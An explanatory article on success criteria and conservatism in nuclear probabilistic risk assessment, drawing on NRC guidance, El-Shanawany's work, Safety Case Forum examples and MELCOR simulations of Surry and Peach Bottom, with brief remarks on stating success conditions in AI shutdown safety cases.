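# Success criteria and conservatism in probabilistic risk assessment and AI safety cases

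## What a success criterion is, and how risk assessments and safety cases use it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will reach a bad outcome and which chains of events lead there. Its main users are nuclear engineers, for whom the bad outcome is usually damage to the reactor core. In Europe it is often called probabilistic safety assessment. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) reduce PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They trace the framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and name the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant.

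A success criterion is the minimum performance that a safety function needs in a given accident. It specifies which equipment must work, how much of it, by when and for how long. Engineers have to set this criterion before they can estimate how likely an accident is. It is an assumption, and a cautious or generous choice can change the calculated accident frequency by orders of magnitude. People who argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe face a similar decision when they claim that a safeguard, such as a shutdown procedure, will work. They have to define a success condition, which is the state that the safeguard must reach, and the time by which it must reach it, to count as having worked.

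### A reactor loses its normal cooling

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators and heats a second water circuit. If the pumps that normally feed the second circuit stop, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, and the core will overheat unless something removes that heat. The plant in this example has three standby pumps to do this. If they don't remove enough heat, the operators have a last resort called feed and bleed, in which they pump cold water into the reactor vessel and let the heated water out through relief valves.

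The loss of the normal pumps is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts the accident sequence. An event tree begins with this event and branches once for each safety function, according to whether the function succeeds or fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal pumps stop once in ten years on average, the standby pumps fail to cool the core once in a thousand demands, and feed and bleed fails one time in ten when the standby pumps have already failed. The tree then has three paths.

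| Standby pumps | Feed and bleed | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Idle | Core safe | 0.0999 |
| Fail | Works | Core safe | 0.00009 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.00001 |

The frequency of the damaging path is 0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. The plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage, for every initiating event in the model. A real model would include losses of grid power, broken pipes, fires, floods and earthquakes in addition to the single event here.

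The 0.1 for feed and bleed is a conditional probability of failure. It may be much higher than the probability of failure on an ordinary day, because a loss of power that stopped the standby pumps may also stop the injection pumps, and a crew that has just missed one action is more likely to miss the next.

A frequency of this kind is also easy to misread as a regular interval. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses its grid connection with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The average time between losses is 20 years, but they need not be evenly spaced. For much rarer events, they call the average interval a theoretical concept. Nobody will observe one reactor for 100,000 years. The frequency is useful because an analyst can combine it with other figures and convert it into the probability of an accident over a given period.

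No single plant loses all its standby cooling often enough for the analyst to get the 0.001 for the standby pumps by counting cases, so the analyst draws a fault tree beneath that branch. A fault tree starts from one failure, here "the standby pumps do not cool the core", and works backward to its causes. Pump A may fail to start, stop after starting, be out of service for maintenance, have no electric power, or sit behind a valve that someone left shut. Pumps B and C each have a similar list. The analyst stops at the level where failure data exist, and the entries at that level are called basic events.

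The analyst now has three branches, one per pump, and must join them to the failure at the top, but the hardware alone does not determine how. If one pump can carry away all the heat, cooling fails only when A, B and C all fail. If the core needs two pumps, cooling fails when any two fail. If it needs all three, any one failure is enough. Engineers write such a criterion as k-out-of-n, which means that at least k of n similar components must work. Until someone chooses k, the analyst cannot complete the tree or justify the 0.001.

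An illustration in the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* shows how easily the choice of success criterion can go unnoticed. The drawing has five pumps in two systems, with A, B and C in one and D and E in the other. Next to it is a list of six minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of failures that defeat both systems. Each cutset pairs one pump from each system, such as A with D. The list is correct only if each system needs all of its pumps. If each system needed only one pump, the only minimal cutset would be all five pumps together, even though the pumps and their failure data would be the same.

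The pumps can also share causes of failure that the drawing doesn't show. One factory may have built all three, and one mechanic may service them all with the wrong grease. When several components fail from a single shared cause, it is called a common-cause failure. NRC lists bad fuel oil, faulty bearings and a plugged radiator as examples for emergency diesel generators, and points out that one cause can produce different symptoms. The same bearing fault can keep one diesel from starting and let another start and then stop. Analysts can give some shared causes, such as a common power supply, their own branch in the fault tree. They represent the rest with a separate common-cause event, since otherwise they would overestimate how much a second and third pump improve reliability.

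### What "cooling works" has to mean

The NRC glossary defines success criteria as the minimum combination of systems and components that can carry out the safety functions after an initiating event. The analyst lists the functions that the plant must perform, such as removing decay heat, then the requirements for systems under each function, and the requirements for individual components under those. To define success for the three standby pumps, the analyst must settle all four parts of the decision.

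The amount of equipment that must work is the part of a success criterion that shows most plainly in the fault tree. It can be a count, such as one of two pumps, or a level of performance, such as half of the maximum flow. A count is easier to put into a tree, but the core's condition depends on the flow. Whether a worn pump that delivers 60 percent of its rated flow counts as working or failed depends on how much water the accident demands. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the commission's own risk analysts, warns that a degraded component may have too little capacity for one sequence and enough for another. An analyst who marks it as failed throughout the model will be wrong about the sequences in which its capacity is enough.

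The criterion also needs a deadline, because water that arrives after the core has overheated is no use. The deadline for starting the pumps depends on how fast the plant heats up and on the point at which the analyst declares the core damaged, often a fuel cladding temperature of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. A typical criterion with a deadline requires a system to start within 30 minutes.

The pumps must also keep running for long enough. The period for which equipment must run to count as a success is its mission time, which is 24 hours for nearly everything in the NRC's own plant models. The handbook describes a diesel generator that broke down 23 hours into a 24-hour test because one cylinder liner had worn out. It failed the test, but if the wear built up gradually with running time, the generator may still have been able to carry out its mission in every blackout sequence in the plant's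 model, because none of them may require it to run that long. The 24-hour mission time is a convention, and a definition of a successful path that the NRC takes from the engineering standard for PRA requires a stable condition that lasts at least 72 hours.

Success can also depend on operators, which a reader of the glossary could easily miss because its entry on success criteria mentions only systems and components, and operator actions appear in the entry on fault trees. In practice the two are hard to separate. Dennis and Campbell, in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, write of success criteria for "system performance and operator timing" together. In feed and bleed, for example, the injection pumps at some plants can force water in against full reactor pressure, and the safety valves let the hot water out. At other plants the pumps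 are too weak, so an operator has to open relief valves in time to bring the pressure down first. The event trees for both kinds of plant may label the same branch "feed and bleed", but at the second kind success requires a person to notice the problem, make a decision and turn a switch before a deadline. The analyst must therefore estimate a human error probability, the chance that people fail to do this correctly in the time they have.

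Analysts usually settle the physical side of these questions with deterministic calculations, which follow one accident through time under fixed assumptions and show whether the core stays cool. A PRA therefore rests on non-probabilistic work. Changing the number of pumps required changes the logic of the tree as well as the numbers in it. NRC therefore counts a change in a success criterion among the typical effects of model uncertainty, which arises when experts have no agreed way to represent something.

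### Realistic, cautious and optimistic choices

Suppose calculations show that one of three standby pumps is probably enough, but with little margin. If the analyst writes "one of three", that is a best estimate, a realistic value with no deliberate bias in either direction. (The NRC glossary reserves the term for deterministic calculations and notes that people sometimes use it wrongly for the mean value of a PRA input.) Writing "two of three" to be safe is a conservatism, a choice that should make the result worse than the realistic one. Optimism is the opposite bias, such as writing "one of three" when the calculations indicate that two are probably needed. Analysts can also keep the realistic value and put a probability distribution around it, which is called best estimate plus uncertainty.

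An analysis can be more or less conservative. For an operator action, the NRC distinguishes a conservative error probability, which the true value is unlikely to exceed, from a bounding one of 1.0, which assumes the operators always fail. It lists success criteria among the parts of a PRA that analysts can treat conservatively.

Design basis analysis, an older way of showing that a reactor is safe, requires the plant to withstand a set list of faults, such as a complete break of the largest coolant pipe, under deliberately cautious assumptions. The calculation contains no probabilities, although a rough judgment of likelihood informs the choice of faults. Its criteria can be much stricter than a realistic model needs. For example, diesel generators must start within ten seconds for accidents that combine a loss of grid power with a loss of coolant, but according to the NRC's handbook, most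 PRA models may screen those accidents out. A diesel that takes fifteen seconds would break the rule but could still count as a success in most of the sequences in the PRA.

Siu and colleagues hold that a PRA should be realistic and that caution belongs in the decision that follows. They quote a 1991 warning from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards that if analysts and regulators each add their own margin, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered." They concede that in practice analysts often begin with cautious assumptions everywhere and refine only the accident sequences that turn out to matter. The finished model is therefore realistic in some places and pessimistic in others, and anyone who reuses it for a new purpose has to be careful.

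Suppose an analyst in the reactor example saves time by assuming that feed and bleed always fails. The calculated frequency of the damaging path rises from one in 100,000 per year to one in 10,000. Later, the plant's owner asks how much risk it would add to take the relief valves out of service. The model shows no increase, because it already assumes that feed and bleed fails. With the original numbers, removing the valves would multiply the frequency of that path by ten. The assumption overstates the total risk but understates the change, so whether it is conservative depends on which question the result is supposed to answer.

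### Where the condition sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its claims are the statements the author wants the reader to accept. The evidence includes test records, calculations and operating history, and the arguments give the reasons why the evidence supports the claims and why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. For the reactor, the main claim might be that the plant can lose its normal pumps without an unacceptable risk of core damage. It would rest on two smaller claims, that the standby pumps will cool the core and that the operators can feed and bleed if the pumps do not. The event tree could supply the argument connecting these claims. A PRA can therefore be part of a safety case, but a safety case does not have to use frequencies.

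Claims should state the success condition. Nobody could check the claim "The standby pumps will cool the core," but evidence can support or undermine "At least two of the three pumps will deliver full flow within 30 minutes and keep it up for 24 hours, without any action by the operators." Suppose the plant runs each pump for an hour every month. Those tests provide direct evidence about whether the pumps start, but rather little about whether they will run for the other 23 hours. A reviewer can see this gap only because the claim contains a number to compare with the test, and with the vaguer wording the same test records would have seemed sufficient.

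Claims about AI systems omit the same details. "The operators can shut the system down" leaves open whether one running copy must stop or all of them, whether they must stop within a second or a day, how long they must stay off, and whether a person has to notice the problem and give the order first.

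## How required equipment and cautious inputs change the calculated risk

The number of pumps that must work can affect the calculated risk more than the reliability of each pump. In the reactor with three standby pumps, suppose that each pump fails one time in a hundred when needed, independently of the others. These figures and the pump figures below are invented for illustration.

If one pump can cool the core, the system fails only when all three pumps fail. The probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the core needs two pumps, the system fails when any two of them fail. There are three possible pairs, and all three pumps may also fail together, so the probability is

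3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 3 in 10,000. This is 298 times the result for one pump. If the core needs all three pumps, the probability is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, or about 3 in 100.

The choice between requiring one pump and requiring two matters more when the pumps are more reliable. Requiring two multiplies the calculated probability of system failure by roughly 3 divided by the failure probability of a single pump. This factor is 28 for pumps that fail one time in ten and about 3,000 for pumps that fail one time in a thousand.

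In the previous section's event tree, the normal pumps stopped once in ten years and feed and bleed failed one time in ten. With those numbers, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is 1 in 100 million per reactor-year if one standby pump is enough, and about 3 in a million if the core needs two.

### Failures that the pumps share

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the pumps have no causes of failure in common. Suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops all three, such as the wrong grease. The probability of the shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the probability that a given pump fails from a separate cause is 0.0095, so each pump's total failure probability is still 0.01.

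| Pumps that must work | Independent failures only | 5% of failures common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two of three | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻² |

With the shared cause included, needing two pumps instead of one makes failure 1.5 times as likely, down from 298 times. The shared cause multiplies the failure probability by 500 when one pump is needed, but by less than three when two are needed, because the third pump no longer gives much extra protection. Even if only 1 percent of failures were common to all three pumps, needing two would make failure only about 4 times as likely as needing one.

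An analyst who ignores common causes will therefore overestimate how much the success criterion matters, and may spend months on heat calculations to show that one pump is enough when using a different brand of grease would reduce the risk more. The ratio shrinks this much only because the shared cause stops all three pumps. If a single power supply feeds pumps A and B but not C, losing it leaves only pump C running. That is enough for a system that needs one pump but not for one that needs two, so the choice of criterion matters again.

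### Giving weight to a doubtful criterion

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know whether one pump is enough. Suppose the calculations support a 95 percent probability that it is, and a 5 percent probability that the core needs two. For independent pumps, the weighted probability of failure is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.000298 = 0.00001585,

or about 16 in a million. The 5 percent doubt supplies 94 percent of this. Measured against the weighted result, an analyst who wrote "one of three" would be 16 times too low, and one who wrote "two of three" would be 19 times too high. A much smaller doubt would still be important. If the chance that the core needs two pumps were only 1 in 300, it would account for half of the result.

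If 5 percent of failures are shared, as in the table, the same doubt accounts for only about 7 percent of the result. It raises the failure probability by less than 3 percent, so the analyst could reasonably leave it out.

No one would observe a failure rate of 16 in a million over many trials. The system fails once in a million demands if one pump is enough, and 298 times in a million if it isn't. The NRC's main guide to uncertainty in PRA, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes randomness, which more knowledge cannot reduce, from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The event and fault trees represent the randomness, such as which pump breaks on a given day. The 5 percent chance that one pump isn't enough reflects a lack of knowledge. More pump tests wouldn't reduce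 it, but a better calculation of the heat in the core might settle the question, and the estimate would then fall to one in a million or rise to 298 in a million.

*Incorporating Success Criteria Uncertainty Into PSA* (El-Shanawany, 2012), a set of workshop slides, proposed weights of this kind for real plants. Its examples come from Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, where one criterion requires one of three emergency boiler feed pumps to start and provide flow. In the usual practice, as El-Shanawany described it, an engineer calculates the flow that the reactor needs, turns it into a cautious statement of how much equipment must work, and builds one fault tree on that statement. He suggested carrying the uncertainty in the calculated flow into a set of alternative fault trees instead. In his illustration, two versions of a tree have weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and a logic gate ensures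 that exactly one applies.

Some uncertainty affects a single basic event rather than the logic of the fault tree. Operators of these reactors can inject nitrogen as a backup way of keeping the chain reaction stopped. They have a deadline because the xenon in the core, which absorbs neutrons, gradually decays after a shutdown. The deadline depends heavily on how the reactor was running beforehand. El-Shanawany judged the error in the calculation to be small by comparison, so the deadline varies mostly because of real differences between shutdowns. Using a single worst-case deadline means modelling every crew as if it were in a hurry, when many would have hours to spare. He proposed working out how often the time available exceeds one, two, six or twelve hours, the steps at which a British method for estimating human error gives credit for extra time. All of the uncertainty then goes into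 the event that the operators fail to inject the nitrogen in time.

For other criteria, the uncertainty belongs in the event tree. Event trees usually branch only into success or failure, but hydrogen in a containment building can burn weakly, burn strongly or detonate, depending on its concentration. Analysts can draw a branch for each range of concentration and assign probabilities that add up to one. El-Shanawany noted that they sometimes do this when modelling what happens after core damage, but rarely when modelling what leads to it.

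He also warned that adding alternatives everywhere would soon make the model too large to build or run, and he recommended screening for the uncertainties that matter. Based on the three-pump example, the analyst could screen by calculating the result under each criterion, with common causes included, and adding weights only where the results differ widely.

### Cautious failure probabilities

Analysts can also use cautious failure probabilities in the tree. A common choice is the 95th percentile, the value that the true probability has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Using it for every component isn't fair, as a small example in El-Shanawany's slides shows. In the example, a system fails if one event occurs, or if two other events occur together. With realistic values, the single event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the pair 1 in 10,000, so the single event accounts for 91 percent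 of the risk and the pair for 9 percent.

In this example the 95th percentile of each input is 3.75 times its realistic value. The single event's probability contains this factor once, but the pair's contains it twice and so rises by a factor of 14. The single event's share becomes 73 percent and the pair's 27 percent. With 99th-percentile inputs, the shares are 51 and 50 percent after rounding. The order never reverses in this example, although it would if the factor were above 10. El-Shanawany pointed out that in practice it is almost impossible to know whether a cautious value is a 95th or a 99th percentile. An owner who read the cautious results might spend half the budget on the pair and too little on the plant's real weak point, the event that can defeat the system on its own.

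Multiplying cautious values also produces a result that is more cautious than any of them. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) multiplied two uncertain probabilities, each with a long tail of high values. The 95th percentile of the product was 3.7 in a million. Multiplying the two 95th percentiles instead gave 14 in a million, which was the 99th percentile of the product, because both inputs are rarely very high at the same time.

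His main result in that paper concerns maintenance. British plants often justify taking a safety system out of service by arguing that the outage is short. To test that argument, the owner has to compare the risk during the outage with the risk on an ordinary day. El-Shanawany proved that cautious failure probabilities make the outage look better than it is in this comparison. Suppose a system has n independent barriers with failure probabilities P₁ to Pₙ. It fails when all of them fail, so its failure probability is

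P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.

When the owner takes barrier j out of service, its factor rises from Pⱼ to 1, which multiplies the calculated risk by 1/Pⱼ. A cautious analyst uses a larger Pⱼ and so calculates a smaller multiplier. If the analyst's Pⱼ is ten times too high, the multiplier will be ten times too low.

He illustrated this with two barriers that each fail one time in a thousand on a realistic estimate and one time in a hundred on a cautious one.

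| | Cautious | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability with both barriers in service | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure probability with one barrier out | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Increase during the outage | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of the year's risk from 12 hours of outage | 12% | 58% |
| Share of the year's risk from 4 days of outage | 53% | 92% |

The arithmetic is right, including the figures for four days. Twelve hours is 0.00137 of a year. On the realistic estimate, the outage contributes 0.00137 × 10⁻³, or 1.37 in a million, and the rest of the year contributes almost exactly 1 in a million. The outage's share is 1.37 out of 2.37, or 58 percent. On the cautious estimate, the two contributions are 13.7 and 99.9 in a million, so the outage's share is 12 percent.

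The cautious model overstates the risk (by a factor of ten during the outage) and misrepresents where it comes from, as did the earlier analyst's assumption that feed and bleed always fails. An owner who relied on the model would believe that 88 percent of the risk arises on ordinary days, and might decide not to pay for faster repairs.

The proof also requires the barriers to be independent. El-Shanawany left out common-cause failure because each barrier is a different kind of system. If 5 percent of each barrier's failures were shared, as in the pump example, the outage would account for about 2.3 percent of the year's risk on the cautious estimate and 2.6 percent on the realistic one. Most of the risk would then come from the shared cause, which can defeat both barriers on any day. The contrast between 12 and 58 percent therefore applies to barriers that really are different, and is a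 poor guide to identical pumps.

### When caution helps and when it does harm

El-Shanawany concluded that caution makes sense in design but is "absolutely flawed" in quantitative risk assessment. The Safety Case Forum, which brings together the companies that run Britain's nuclear sites, took a milder view in its guide to writing safety cases, *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015). The guide accepts that PRA should normally use best estimates and that design basis analysis must be cautious, and most of its advice is about how much caution is enough.

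One reason for caution is that a modest error in an input sometimes has an enormous effect. The forum's example is a radioactive liquid whose strength varies from batch to batch. An analyst who uses the average strength may get the dose from a spill roughly right, but the strongest batches may produce enough heat to start kinds of accident that the analyst never considered. Engineers call this a cliff edge. A success criterion can also have a cliff edge. If the core needs slightly more water than one pump can deliver, the criterion changes from one pump to two, and for independent pumps the calculated risk rises by a factor of 298. Assuming that one pump is enough is therefore risky when the margin is only a few percent, even if that is the best estimate.

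Analysts often don't know how uncertain an input is. A single sample of a waste material, for example, gives no distribution from which to calculate a 90th percentile. The forum advises raising the measured value somewhat, based on what is known about how such samples vary. An analyst can also present wishful thinking as a best estimate. The forum describes a safety case whose author knew of two fires in a facility in ten years, argued that new precautions had ruled out further fires, and then used a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The record suggested a rate 2,000 times higher, and the precautions did not address causes that had not yet arisen.

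Convenience is often a sound reason to use cautious inputs. If a building holds many sealed radioactive sources and would be safe even if every source were as strong as the strongest, analysts don't need to assess each one. Cautious numbers are also easier to defend. El-Shanawany conceded that an analyst can nearly always find a cautious figure that few people will challenge, while a best estimate invites criticism, and that this could matter in a legal dispute.

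The rules of design basis analysis also require caution, but only in some inputs. Under the British regulator's principles, which the forum cites, analysts should use best estimates of how often internal faults start, and cautious estimates only for natural hazards, because the data on extreme events are poor.

One argument against cautious inputs is that their effects multiply. To estimate the dose from an airborne release, an analyst multiplies the amount of material, the fraction that escapes and the fraction that gets past the filters. If the analyst makes each of these ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is a thousand times too high. The forum warns that analysts often don't realize how quickly this happens. One company routinely calculated both a worst-case dose and a best estimate, and the worst case was about 200 times higher. When the company reviewed its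 assumptions, it found that the best estimate also contained many cautious choices and was already conservative enough.

Too much caution can waste money and damage trust in the analysis. At one site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock.

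Conservatism can also create new hazards. Designers at another plant gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The coils cooled the liquid too much, so the staff shut down two and wrote an instruction for bringing one back into use. Nobody considered that an idle coil might develop a leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A later safety review found the fault, and the plant withdrew the instruction before any harm occurred.

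The forum's longest example involves a success criterion. A store held packages of radioactive material that needed forced ventilation to stay cool. The safety analysts asked specialists whether the packages would release anything if the ventilation failed. After four weeks, the specialists replied that they could not prove a release was impossible. The analysts therefore assumed a release would occur. Several weeks later, they had a safety case that required an extra fan with its own power supply and generator, strict limits on maintenance, and a new emergency procedure that staff would practice every year. Even with these measures, the calculated risk was uncomfortably high.

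When the analysts went back to the specialists, they learned that the heat calculation had ignored conduction, had not considered in detail the temperature at which the packages would release anything, and had assumed that nobody would ever restore forced cooling, so the temperature rose until it leveled off. A more detailed calculation showed that no release could reasonably occur. The assumption about cooling determined how long the packages had to survive without it, which is part of the definition of success, but the specialists had chosen it because it was easier to model. How much credit to give for restoring a lost function is a separate question that depends on repair records.

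These examples come from real cases, but outsiders can't check them because the forum doesn't name the sites. The forum's members pay for safety cases, so they have an interest in cheaper ones. The examples show how caution can backfire, but not how often it does or how many accidents it has prevented.

When a calculation multiplies several inputs, the forum recommends cautious values, near the 95th percentile, for about two of them and mean values for the rest. It adapted this rule from the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration. The rule limits how much the margins compound, but the result is still quite cautious. In El-Shanawany's example, setting two inputs at their 95th percentiles put the product at its 99th.

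The forum also suggests a method similar to the weighted success criterion. In one set of 10,000 waste consignments, the average activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels and the highest was 29. Using 29 for every consignment would greatly overstate the risk, while using the average would hide the dangerous ones. The method treats the most active 1 percent as a separate case, with its own consequences and one-hundredth of the accident frequency, so the analysis accounts for both how dangerous these consignments are and how rare they are.

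Even a harmless shortcut can cause trouble when people reuse the result. The forum describes safety cases that cite the same margin each time a problem comes to light, until the problems together use up the margin and the argument becomes optimistic without anyone noticing. It therefore asks authors to label their cautious and optimistic assumptions in the text.

### What the U.S. nuclear regulator asks for

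The U.S. policy goes back to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), which committed the commission to using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allow, as a complement to its older deterministic rules. The commission acknowledged that regulators had dealt with gaps in their knowledge by imposing requirements they hoped were conservative, and that PRA had exposed some of those gaps. It wanted to use PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism, but also to support new requirements where the analysis showed a need. One commenter on the draft thought the policy leaned toward deregulation, while another worried that PRA would become an additional layer of regulation.

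A PRA standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) sets the technical requirements. Analysts must identify and characterize the uncertainties in their inputs and models, and have other experts review the PRA, but the standard doesn't specify how to treat the uncertainties. Drouin and colleagues wrote their guide largely to explain how. For each uncertain modeling choice, such as a success criterion, they ask which part of the PRA it affects, what approach or assumption the analyst used, how that approach or assumption changes the results, and whether it has a conservative bias.

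If a PRA omits a type of accident, Drouin and colleagues allow the plant's owner to cover it with a conservative or bounding analysis. They also describe how to compare results with the NRC's acceptance limits when the uncertainty is large. An owner may therefore use a cautious success criterion, but has to say so and show how it affects the results.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), a 2006 document posted online years later, noted that the commission had not revised the policy statement since 1995. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, still cited it as the vision behind the agency's research. Drouin and colleagues, whose guide replaced a 2009 version, used the 2009 edition of the PRA standard and expected later editions to keep its requirements on uncertainty.

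Nuclear News' *NRC to hold workshop on improving realism in probabilistic risk assessment* (2025) reported that the NRC would hold a two-day public meeting that autumn on making PRA models more closely reflect the design and actual behavior of plants. In December, the NRC (2025) scheduled a continuation for January 7, 2026.

The NRC is also carrying out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to a letter from its advisory committee on reactor safeguards about the committee's July meeting (ACRS, 2026). An applicant under Part 53 of those regulations needs a PRA or another systematic risk evaluation, according to ANS's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026). In August 2026 the NRC asked for public comment on draft guidance for its own reviewers, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026). The draft covers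 both kinds of analysis and would supplement the existing guidance.

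## Computer simulations of how much equipment is enough

Engineers use computer simulations to find out whether one pump can cool a reactor core during an accident, because they can't test this by cutting off coolant to a working reactor. They choose an accident sequence and a physical limit that stands in for core damage, usually a temperature. They run the sequence with part of the safety equipment switched off, then repeat it with less and less equipment until the simulated core crosses the limit. The smallest set of equipment that keeps the core below the limit becomes the success criterion.

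The NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria*, by Esmaili, Helton and colleagues (2011), applies this method to two American plants. Surry has pressurized-water reactors, and Peach Bottom has boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel. The NRC keeps its own PRA models of U.S. plants, called standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models, and had taken most of the models' success criteria from the plants' owners. Some owners had used cautious design basis calculations, and others had used realistic ones. As a result, plants that should behave alike in an accident had different criteria, and part of any difference in their calculated risk came from the analysts' methods.

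The simulations used MELCOR, a computer code that divides a plant into compartments and tracks how water, steam and heat move between them. The Surry model splits the core into ten levels and five rings and follows each of the three coolant loops separately. Analysts had already compared MELCOR with laboratory experiments and with the accident at Three Mile Island.

### A temperature that stands in for core damage

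The engineering standard for PRA defines core damage as the core losing its water and heating up until analysts expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to affect public health if the material escaped. A simulation needs a numerical threshold, so Esmaili and colleagues used about 2,900 degrees Fahrenheit as a reference point. At that temperature, the zirconium cladding around the fuel begins to react much more energetically with steam. They simulated power losses and pipe breaks at both plants and noted when the cladding reached this temperature. They compared that time with when the warning signs traditionally used by PRA analysts appeared, such as changes in the water level in the vessel and the temperature at the core's outlet.

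They chose a peak cladding temperature of 2,200 degrees. The cladding always reached this temperature before the energetic reaction, but not excessively early, and the interval was fairly similar across accidents and reactor types. One alternative, waiting 30 minutes after the core outlet passed 1,200 degrees, could come too late. The federal rules for emergency cooling systems also use the 2,200-degree limit, and its margin there covers uncertainty in calculations of large pipe breaks. In a PRA, the margin also lets analysts use one limit for every sequence.

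The margin varies between accidents. In one simulated blackout at Surry, with heavy leaks from the coolant pump seals, the cladding reached 2,200 degrees after 2.14 hours. The fuel still melted when the analysts restored water injection at that moment, but not when they restored it half an hour earlier. In a simulated blackout at Peach Bottom, restoring injection at 2,200 degrees quickly stopped the heating. An analyst who counted any recovery before 2,200 degrees as a success would therefore be too optimistic about the Surry blackout.

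### Removing equipment after a pipe break

Surry has three ways of replacing water lost through a broken pipe. High-head pumps can inject against high pressure, but their flow is limited. Low-head pumps deliver much more water, but only after the pressure in the reactor has dropped. Accumulators, one on each coolant loop, are tanks of water pressurized with nitrogen that discharge when the reactor's pressure falls far enough. For a large break (more than six inches across), the SPAR model required one low-head pump and the accumulators on both unbroken loops.

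The table gives the peak cladding temperature, rounded to the nearest 10 degrees Fahrenheit, in runs with different equipment. A dash means the analysts did not run that combination with the plant's standby feedwater available.

| Equipment that works | 4-inch break | 6-inch break | 8-inch break | 10-inch break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-head pump, two accumulators | 1,670 | – | – | – |
| One low-head pump, one accumulator | Core damage at 16 min | 1,320 | 970 | 690 |
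| One low-head pump, one high-head pump | 1,310 | 930 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| One low-head pump only | Core damage at 16 min | Core damage at 10 min | – | – |
| One high-head pump only | 1,720 | Core damage at 17 min | – | – |

With a 4-inch break, the core needs two accumulators as well as a low-head pump to survive. With a 6-inch break, the pump and one accumulator are enough. The wider break is easier to handle because the pressure falls faster. In the 4-inch run with one accumulator, the low-head pump began delivering water after 27 minutes, 11 minutes after the cladding crossed the limit. It began after 11 minutes in the 6-inch run and after five in the 8-inch run. The high-head pump, by contrast, can keep up with a 4-inch leak on its own but not with a 6-inch one.

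The NRC changed the large-break criterion for Surry and similar plants. The models now require the low-head pump and either one accumulator or one high-head pump, instead of the low-head pump and two accumulators. Esmaili and colleagues acknowledged that MELCOR's suitability was least certain for large breaks, which develop within minutes. They relied on the margin to compensate, since the hottest successful large-break run stayed 706 degrees below the limit. The runs also suggested that the criterion for medium breaks (two to six inches) could be refined, but the NRC kept it.

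### From two relief valves to one

Feed and bleed, the last resort in the earlier reactor example, needs a way to let hot water out. The SPAR models for Surry and similar plants required two relief valves and one high-head pump. Esmaili and colleagues simulated a loss of both normal and standby feedwater with one valve and one pump, and assumed that the operators did nothing to start feed and bleed.

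Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the reactor's pressure rises until the relief valve opens by itself. The escaping steam fills a tank and bursts its safety disk. Pressure then builds in the containment building and triggers the high-head pump. The analysts ran this sequence three times, changing how soon the reactor shut down and how much power it had been producing.

| Hours after feedwater stops | Surry's power, immediate shutdown | Surry's power, shutdown after 29 seconds | 13.9% more power, shutdown after 27 seconds |
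|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generators boil dry | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Signal to start injection | 1.96 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| Water first falls below the top of the fuel | 10.90 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Injection tank runs low | 9.43 | 8.35 | 8.24 |
| Cladding passes 2,200 °F | 13.53 | 11.80 | 11.68 |

In the two runs with a delayed shutdown, the water level fell below the top of the core after about 1.6 hours, but the pump raised it again before the core heated up much. One valve and one pump then kept the core cool for hours. The 29-second delay had a large effect because a reactor produces as much heat in half a minute at full power as it does in many minutes after shutdown.

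All three runs still ended in core damage. The tank of injection water ran low after eight to nine hours, and the simulation did not include recirculation, in which the pumps reuse water collected at the bottom of the containment building. Esmaili and colleagues treated the late damage as an artifact of that omission. Their result supports a criterion of one valve for the first eight hours or so, and the PRA has to model recirculation, or refilling the tank, as a separate function.

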